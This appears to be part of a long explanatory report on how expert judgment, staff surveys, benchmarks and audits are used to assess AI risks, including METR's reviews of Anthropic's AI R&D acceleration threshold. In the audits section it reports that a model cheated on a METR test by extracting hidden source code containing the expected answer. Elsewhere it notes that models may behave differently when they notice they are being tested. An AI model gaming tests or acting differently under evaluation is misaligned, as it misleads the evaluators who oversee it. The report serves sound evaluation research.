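The second survey is unusual because it included a question with a measurable answer. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Thirty superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the result of a laboratory trial that gave 153 novices eight weeks to learn three basic skills relevant to making a virus. A random half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the language models of mid-2025. The invented panel has to answer nearly the same question.

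| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | With language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters, median prediction | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages come from only 5 of 76 people and 4 of 77, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from language models. But the 95% interval around the 5.2% runs from about 2% to 13%, below even the superforecasters' 16%.

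The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the result, even though they knew the most about the laboratory work. Much of their error came from overestimating novices without AI, 30% of whom they expected to succeed with the internet alone. Perhaps people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it is at first. Their median forecasts for novices with and without a model were 10 points apart, close to the superforecasters' 8, so they may have been no worse at judging what a model adds. With only 17 virologists and one trial, the difference between the groups of forecasters could also be partly chance.

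This weakens the case for the invented panel to defer to the two biologists on whether a novice could finish a procedure. They may still be the best judges of whether the model's instructions are correct. A panel could ask them about the instructions and use trials, or the experience of people who teach beginners, to estimate how often novices succeed.

The trial result changed estimates of total risk surprisingly little. Of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what people would conclude if a future trial found a success rate of 25% with language models and 5% without. The median risk then rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in novices' success would only slightly more than double the risk.

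That may be right, because an outbreak also requires someone who wants to cause one, has the necessary materials and isn't stopped, and a language model may not affect these conditions much. But then a panel could be badly wrong about what a model enables without its estimate of total harm revealing the mistake. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so a repeat with current ones could give a very different result.

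### Narrow questions or one direct question

The people who built the nine attack models have debated their approach with a critic who would instead show cybersecurity experts a new AI model and everything it can do, then ask how much total damage it is likely to cause in a year. The experts could explain their reasoning and do their own calculations, but no fixed formula would combine their answers.

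The critic's main argument is that the formula leaves out how attackers and defenders react. Suppose that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. Total damage is $10 million. If AI raises the success rate to 10%, the formula gives $20 million. But higher profits might attract twice as many criminals, raising the damage to $40 million. Or companies might improve their defences until the success rate fell back to 5%, returning the damage to $10 million. An expert who thinks about the whole problem can take such reactions into account. A more complicated formula can too, but every added link needs another estimate.

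The modellers accept that their formula treats defences as fixed and its factors as independent, but they doubt that experts would account for defenders' reactions any better in their heads. Participants in their workshops said narrow questions were easier to think about, and some older research on eliciting probabilities found that breaking a question down improves the answers. The modellers admit that combining the answers could undo any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions.

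The modellers also say that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. The critic considers this a bad reason to prefer such questions. If experts agree on every factor but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about the formula, and the organiser has hidden that disagreement by choosing the formula for them. The modellers reply that some disagreements about the total arise only because experts imagine different attacks, and that narrow questions help everyone think about the same one.

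The malware study partly supports both sides. Its question was about as narrow as such questions get, yet people still interpreted it differently, so a broad question would probably have confused them more. But even after a discussion meant to clear up misunderstandings, the two groups remained 34 points apart on the hardest puzzle because of a substantive disagreement. A formula that passed only their average, 58%, to the next step would have hidden that disagreement.

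The two sides disagree less about what experts should see. The critic points out that experts learn little from benchmark scores about a model whose abilities they can examine in more detail. The modellers agree that relying on two benchmarks is probably their biggest weakness, and they plan to add more realistic tests, transcripts and reports of real incidents. Whether experts are asked a narrow question or a direct one, they need qualitative evidence to get from benchmark scores to a risk estimate.

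The modellers' strongest argument is that an explicit model helps people decide what to do after the estimate. A company or regulator can't tell from a direct answer of $20 million which stage of an attack to defend or which safeguard would reduce the damage most. The experts could say which factors they thought determined the total, but an explicit model lets others change one factor and see the effect. The critic agrees that this openness is valuable but would use the narrow estimates as evidence for an overall judgment instead of multiplying them to get a total.

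Both sides refer to nuclear power, where engineers calculate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of individual parts. The critic thinks the comparison makes the attack models look better than they are, because reactor estimates rely far more on calculation. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raise a related difficulty in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts. Engineers can largely list the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system. European guidance tells developers to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those are.

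Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same AI risk. The modellers would like to run both and use the direct estimates to check the formula, but experts' time is expensive. Ransomware would be a good first test because some of its damage becomes known within a year or two. An organiser could randomly assign half the experts to the narrow questions and half to the direct one, then see which group's estimates were closer to the actual damage. Victims often don't disclose attacks, however, so the damage figure would itself be an estimate.

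## How frontier developers decide when benchmarks no longer separate models

Developers have to make decisions about each new model before anyone has settled how best to estimate the harm it could do. One danger is that a model that could do the work of AI researchers might help its developer build far more capable models faster than anyone could learn to control them. Developers test for this ability with programming and research tasks that have checkable answers, but many of these tests are now saturated.

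At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a high result on an automated test prompts the group to look at slower, more detailed evidence, such as tests by specialists, but does not prove that a model is dangerous. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also uses test results as an early warning, after which internal governance bodies review the company's response.

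Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", who oversees the policy. In 2026 the company began explaining its reasoning in periodic Risk Reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board, may ask outsiders to review these reports. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report.

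The three companies' rules on automated AI research contain some numbers, but these describe how fast AI improves, not a model's benchmark scores.

| Company | Number in the rule | Capability described in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Since July 2026, progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much | In February 2026, fully automating research in key fields |
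| OpenAI | A whole generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | As useful as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer or, at a higher level, a superhuman research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | Progress well above historical rates (in February 2025, the example was a doubling) | Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

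Somebody therefore has to judge whether a model fits a description, or whether AI is the reason that progress has sped up.

### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic had to make such a judgment about its model Claude Opus 4.6 in its February 2026 *Risk Report*. The company argued that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers, and so was not close to automating AI research as a whole. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other sciences, because its staff understand that field best.

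Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees to judge whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold.

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, obtained the survey questions and some other unpublished material from Anthropic. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR graded each problem it found as minor, significant or critical. It found no critical problems, the kind that would have made it disagree with the main conclusion.

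| Problem | METR's grade |
| --- | --- |
| The lowest answer on offer was "under 50%" | Significant |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation | Significant |
| Anthropic gave no argument for using AI research as a proxy for other fields | Significant |
| The title and wording pointed towards ruling the capability out | Minor |
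| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor |

The answer options were probably the most serious problem. "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" covered both someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45%. Sixteen people choosing that option could have an average estimate close to zero or just under 50%, and a company that wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs to know which. METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

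The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the stricter safety level that Anthropic associated with this capability, and Anthropic told employees in the introduction that their answers would be a main input on "ruling out or in ASL-4". The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not object to telling people what a survey was for, but thought this wording could anchor them towards understating what the model could do.

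Five of the 16 people first gave an answer higher than "under 50%". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. This is plausible, since even the cybersecurity experts in the malware study misread their question. But some of the other 11 may have misread the question in the opposite direction, and nobody checked. Correcting errors in only one direction biases a survey even if every correction is right. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had seen only summaries of the conversations, which gave no sign of strong pressure.

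One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In the original version of its review, METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not directly answer. METR also pointed out that the Risk Report had left the word "modest" out of its description of the software improvements, which made the survey's result look slightly stronger than it was. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, and dropped them from the updated version of its review. "Under 50%" would be no more informative after these corrections, although the Risk Report would describe the survey more accurately.

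METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied heavily on other evidence. Its own tests had shown the model's limits, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it was substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Without this evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic did not have those months of public use when it released the model, but it did have some better evidence than the survey, including examples of the model's mistakes, which it shared with METR privately.

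The objection about full automation had the most influence on what came later, or at least anticipated it. Suppose a model did all the programming, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose the direction of the research. Many of the 16 employees could truthfully have said that the model had not fully automated AI research, yet progress might still become several times faster.

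### When most of the staff say no

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys a few months earlier, when the company assessed Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's test was whether most of the employees surveyed thought the model couldn't automate a junior researcher's job, and whether most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Greenblatt agreed with the company's conclusion but not with the majority rule. He argued that if a quarter of the staff thought a model could do the job, that would be strong evidence of a real chance that it could.

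How strong it would be depends on how often employees are wrong. Suppose half of them would say yes if the model could do the job, and a tenth would say yes if it couldn't. Each yes then multiplies the odds that it can by 5 (0.5/0.1), and each no multiplies them by 5/9 (0.5/0.9). If the five higher answers in the Opus 4.6 survey count as yeses and the other 11 as noes, the survey multiplies the odds by

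5⁵ × (5/9)¹¹ ≈ 4.9

A majority rule would treat the same answers as a clear no. If four people had said yes instead of five, the result would have been 0.54, so one person's answer could turn the survey from evidence for the capability into evidence against it.

The follow-ups matter even more. With 15 noes and the sixteenth person left out, the odds fall by a factor of about 6,700. That figure isn't credible, because colleagues share tools and opinions, and some of the noes came only after the employer asked again. Still, on these assumptions, a few private conversations affected the result far more than the original survey did.

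Asking for percentages would preserve the minority's view. If 12 people said 5% and four said 80%, the mean would be about 24%, although three-quarters of them considered the capability very unlikely. Greenblatt also wanted Anthropic to publish the exact questions, make sure employees had used the model for more than a week or two, and build tests from tasks that take a person one or two weeks.

### Why METR distrusts self-reported productivity

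METR's doubts about the survey came partly from its own research. From February to June 2025, it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The tasks took about 20% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

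METR began collecting new data in August 2025, but more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, according to its 2026 update, quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some others. Measuring time also became harder because some developers had several AI agents working at once.

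Developers who took part in METR's trial tended to hold back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose AI cuts the time for half of a developer's tasks by 60% and for the other half by 10%. If all the tasks are equally long, the average saving is 35%. If the developer submits only the tasks with the smaller saving, the researchers will measure 10%. METR therefore considered its new estimate a probable lower limit on AI's effect.

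The slowdown found in 2025 is a poor guide to the effect of current tools. The gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason to distrust self-reports, but there is no fixed discount to apply to them, because the gap may be wider or narrower with today's models and the method that could measure it no longer works well. METR still runs surveys because they are cheap and can cover questions that are hard to study otherwise, but it regards them as a flawed addition to other evidence.

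### From a researcher's job to the pace of progress

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity, summarises the new threshold in an Anthropic policy that took effect in July. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than extra computing power or other inputs.

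A company can meet these conditions while people still direct the research, so the new threshold covers the case that METR had raised. Applying it requires a measure of capability that keeps working after individual benchmarks are saturated. Anthropic uses the AECI, its own version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, chosen so that

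expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

fits the observed scores as well as possible. Take two models with capabilities of 130 and 140, and let a be 0.1. On an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 100, they score 95% and 98%. On one with a difficulty of 140, they score 27% and 50%. The easy benchmark hardly separates them but the hard one does, and models that have taken both tests link the two to the same scale.

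Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period up to 15 July. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction because its best task-based tests were saturated. Anthropic's report also discussed an unreleased model, "Model 2", about which two of the company's measures gave different impressions. On the AECI, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, a lead Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview.

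Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work without trying to give it a wide range of general skills. If so, the broad index understates the model's ability at the work the threshold covers. The narrower test is also an awkward basis for measuring a rate of progress, because a later model can score lower on it, as Mythos 5 did compared with Mythos Preview.

In its published report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an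 acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The two phrases are close as estimates, but they imply very different verdicts because the threshold is at two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgments are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

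### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

In other recent work, METR (2026) needed more than benchmark scores to assess Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic gave it results from 212 benchmarks, and METR also used a questionnaire about the model's abilities, an interview with an Anthropic staff member, and a few tests of its own.

METR had much more evidence for its other publication of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for 11 weeks. They examined benchmark results for released and unreleased models and data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and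 October 2025.

| Basis | Pace compared with earlier |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty, which is why other analyses give results outside it. If an analyst assumes a larger gap in difficulty between the hardest tasks and the rest, models that solve the hardest tasks appear to have improved more. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right.

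Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow period before October 2025 could also exaggerate the acceleration. But the newest unreleased models make it look more like a lasting change of pace than a single jump.

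METR also used a different baseline, comparing recent progress with the pace over the whole earlier period, whereas the baseline in Anthropic's rule is the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year on average, by 12 in its best sustained stretch, and now rises by 19. Progress is then 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the best stretch. If earlier progress was uneven enough, a figure near two on METR's measure could therefore be clearly below two on Anthropic's.

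The trend can't show why progress sped up, so METR had to combine it with other evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, by October 2026.

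The 80% figure came from judgment rather than a formula, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up was due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier rate. Under Anthropic's rule, AI need only be a plausible cause, so no one has to distinguish 1.8 times from double.

Anthropic's employees also gave much larger numbers. In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that the employees were also answering a different question, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare may still have to wait for computers, and ten quick experiments may all fail.

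In Cotra's calculation, both figures could be right. If more computing power and better methods each used to contribute half of progress, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they must work nine times as fast, because progress rises with the square root of their speed. With other plausible assumptions, Cotra gets four to nine times. As the easy ideas run out, sustaining the new pace takes even more work, so the present figure may be around ten.

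The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak support for either figure. Modest changes to the assumptions halve the calculated figure, and the polls rely on the kind of self-report that METR's trial found unreliable. The calculation does show that individuals can speed up a lot while the company as a whole speeds up much less.

It is unclear how far the finding extends beyond benchmarks. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. An AI model may be excellent at running experiments but poor at choosing which ones are worth running.

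Anthropic used a forecast to decide whether it had met its threshold. In early November, in the filing for its planned share sale, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. Its policy allowed this through the words "observe or expect", so the company did not have to establish whether the true figure was 1.8 or 2.1. This is a sensible way to use a threshold nobody can measure precisely, although outsiders will find a company's expectations harder to check than its measurements.

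### What the redactions hide

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR noted where the redactions affected its conclusions and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

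Readers can see the AECI trend and the range of estimates that METR drew from it, but the redactions hide the material that matters most for deciding whether AI is behind the speed-up and whether it will continue. Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that readers also can't see METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

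The missing evidence might not have settled either question. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. An outside expert who saw all of it might reasonably have estimated AI's share at 50% instead of 80%, but no one outside can see all of it.

Even the visible trend depends on information that only Anthropic can supply. Mowshowitz writes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding the recent internal models makes that argument hard to maintain and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it worked from scores that Anthropic provided.

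People without this information had mostly expected less. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

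## AI audits: checking scores against expert reading of the work

Readers can't check METR's judgment against evidence that Anthropic has redacted, but anyone can run a benchmark's tests on open-source code and then ask an expert to read it. In a March note, METR (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems fix real problems in open-source software. A fix succeeds on the benchmark if it passes the project's automated tests, but in practice a maintainer also has to agree to merge it into the project.

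Four maintainers of the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, The Decoder reports. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests. LeadDev puts the share at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, according to a summary on daily.dev. Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or broke other code. More seriously, many did not solve the underlying problem.

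The maintainers also reviewed human-written fixes that their projects had already merged, without knowing which fixes those were. They accepted only about two-thirds of the human fixes. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI code by the rate for human code. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's fixes and 68% of the human ones, the model's adjusted rate is 50%.

This adjustment assumes that maintainers never accept bad code, so it could overstate the models' performance. If maintainers accept 68% of good fixes and 10% of bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% means that only about 41% of the fixes were good. The study also put the models at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, whereas a human developer would revise the code after a maintainer's comments, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The newest models in the study date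 from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

Inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions affects the verdict on a single fix more than it affects the average. With an acceptance rate of 50%, the standard error over 296 independent decisions is about 2.9 points, far less than the 24-point gap. But reviewing more fixes doesn't cancel out the error of a maintainer who is always too strict, and there were only four maintainers. Similarly, if the invented panel read fifty transcripts instead of five, lapses of attention would even out, but a bias shared by all the readers would remain.

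Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write a test to check one particular change, so it may reject a different solution that works just as well. A benchmark can therefore count some bad fixes as successes and some good ones as failures. If the two kinds of error cancel out, the overall score will be about right even though many individual results are wrong.

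Reading the work can also show that a model cheated. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The score depended heavily on how METR treated such cases. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them by cheating. Its score is 60% if the evaluators count the cheated tasks as successes, 45% if they count them as failures and 53% if they leave them out. A panel that received only one of these figures would not know that the evaluators had chosen how to count the cheated tasks.

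### Writing the maintainer's standard into the score

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn the maintainers' judgment into a benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) say that more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers also wrote the marking criteria, which cover correctness, style and the quality of the model's own tests. Some criteria are "blockers", which code must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A solution that fails a blocker scores 0, and any other solution gets a weighted sum of the criteria it meets.

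Giving a solution zero if it fails a blocker stops good style from making up for a serious bug, but it makes the average harder to interpret. If one solution earns 90% and another fails a blocker, the average is 45%, the same as for two solutions that earn 45% each. Lu and colleagues also report the share of solutions that clear every blocker, which helps distinguish these cases.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, has 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version, requires larger code changes, and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. The new version separates the models much more clearly.

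| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

Across the eight models Cognition lists, the gap between best and worst grew from 10.7 points to 27.8. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. A panel with only the older scores might have thought it nearly as good as GPT-6 Astra. The stricter criteria probably explain part of the change, but the tasks also became larger and more varied, so a panel can't tell from the scores how much.

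In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code that the project merged. Human and automated reviewers often found subtle faults in the merged code, including a security hole in one case. This suggests another reason why METR's maintainers rejected a third of the human fixes. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because a careful second reading found something that the first had missed. If the second reading was better informed, its disagreement with the first should not be counted as noise.

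Fixed criteria apply the same standard to every solution, but they only cover faults the maintainers thought of beforehand. Someone who reads each solution can notice others. A panel can combine the two by scoring solutions with the criteria and having experts read a random sample for faults the criteria miss.

### Work that only people can mark

Some research tasks cannot be scored by running tests. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities because it did so well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. On a more open-ended research task, however, staff saw it choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. The scores alone would have missed this weakness, although one task can't show how common it is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents do substantially worse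 when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

METR included more such tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

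The models are still improving at evaluation design. METR rated recent ones, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than real usefulness, because otherwise the two findings would conflict.

METR's researchers are well placed to judge evaluations because they design them for a living, but they may prefer designs that resemble their own. Mixing in proposals by people and hiding who wrote each one would help check for this, as METR did with the maintainers. Another check is to run the designs and see whether they teach us anything new about a model, though that takes much longer. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

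### Letter grades for AI companies

In the AI Safety Index, experts judge companies instead of models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the index. In the December 2025 edition, eight reviewers graded eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and plans for controlling very powerful AI. They worked from 35 indicators, ranging from benchmark results to whistleblowing policies. The institute converted their letter grades to points and averaged them. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+.

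Part of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, through the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey*. Most of its 34 questions are multiple-choice, and the institute kept the same questions as in the previous edition so that readers could compare companies over time. Sixteen of them concern whistleblowing. One covers how fast a company responds to a report, with options ranging from no timelines to a decision within 90 days and a right to go to the board if the company misses its deadlines. Companies may skip any question, and the institute planned to publish the answers after the grading.

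Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, but they describe what a policy promises, and a company can have an excellent procedure that its staff are afraid to use. The written answers can also leave reviewers uncertain. When the survey asked companies with a private whistleblowing policy why they kept it private, Anthropic referred reviewers to a section of its website and said it expected to share more soon. One reviewer might treat such a policy as missing, while another might give the company the benefit of the doubt. Neither has misread the answer, and more discussion would not tell them what the policy contains.

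Averaging hides disagreement between reviewers. On a scale where A is 4 points and F is 0, grades of A, B, D and F average 2.0, or a C, the same as four Cs. Readers can take the C more or less at face value if all four reviewers gave it, but if the grades were split, they should want to know what the reviewers disagreed about. An overall average also lets good information-sharing make up for a weak plan to prevent catastrophe.

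### A cardiac arrest detector in Copenhagen

Z-Inspection is a procedure in which people from several disciplines examine one AI system in the setting where people use it. The team first agrees on the scope and checks its members for conflicts of interest. It then works through scenarios of the system in use, asks what could go wrong and for whom, and compares the developers' claims with the evidence. Finally, it links the problems it found to the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI and makes recommendations, but doesn't give the system a score.

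*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) applies the procedure to a system that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. The assessment team included philosophers, social scientists and policy makers as well as technical, legal and medical experts.

The system looked accurate in an earlier study by Blomberg and colleagues of 108,607 recorded calls, including 918 cardiac arrests. It did better than dispatchers on the measure that seems to matter most.

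| | Dispatchers | AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| Median time to recognition | 54 seconds | 44 seconds |

The difference in the second row amounts to about 1,600 extra false alarms, because almost all the calls were about something else. Of about 107,700 such calls, 1.2% is roughly 1,300 false alarms and 2.7% is roughly 2,900. The Z-Inspection team raised the possible harm from extra false alarms, such as sending an ambulance to someone who doesn't need it.

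In a later randomised trial, some dispatchers saw the alerts during calls. They recognised 93.1% of the cardiac arrests that the system had flagged, compared with 90.5% for dispatchers who saw no alerts. This difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial did not clearly show that the system's ability to detect cardiac arrests helped dispatchers recognise them.

The team's discussions suggested why. The system gave no reason for an alert, so a dispatcher who disagreed with it had little information for judging it, and it was unclear how much weight to give it. Dispatchers had received limited training with the system and did not fully trust it. The team also worried that the system might work less well for callers with accents or unusual voices, because the training data might include too few of them. If these callers were a small minority, poor performance on their calls would barely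 change the overall accuracy figure.

These were mostly well-founded questions rather than measured faults. The team showed that nobody had good evidence that the system worked for callers with accents, but it did not show that the system failed them. A hospital could settle the question by calculating accuracy separately for those callers. The expert reading was most useful for identifying that this figure was missing.

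The procedure's reliability is harder to judge. A Z-Inspection team writes one joint account, so readers can't compare its members' separate judgments as they can with grant reviewers' scores. A second team with different members might well raise other problems. That matters more when a panel must decide whether to approve a system than when it is listing things to check, since an extra item on the list adds little work.

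### Evaluators inside the companies

The maintainers, the index's reviewers and the Copenhagen team could all read only what others gave them. Outside testers of frontier models have also had limited access. METR had only ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September assessment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses too much, because a model may do harm inside the company long before then. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't see by using the model. Models can also behave differently when they notice they're being tested.

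In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. It said evaluators needed to understand how tests can go wrong and should hold no shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members use company equipment and internal tools.

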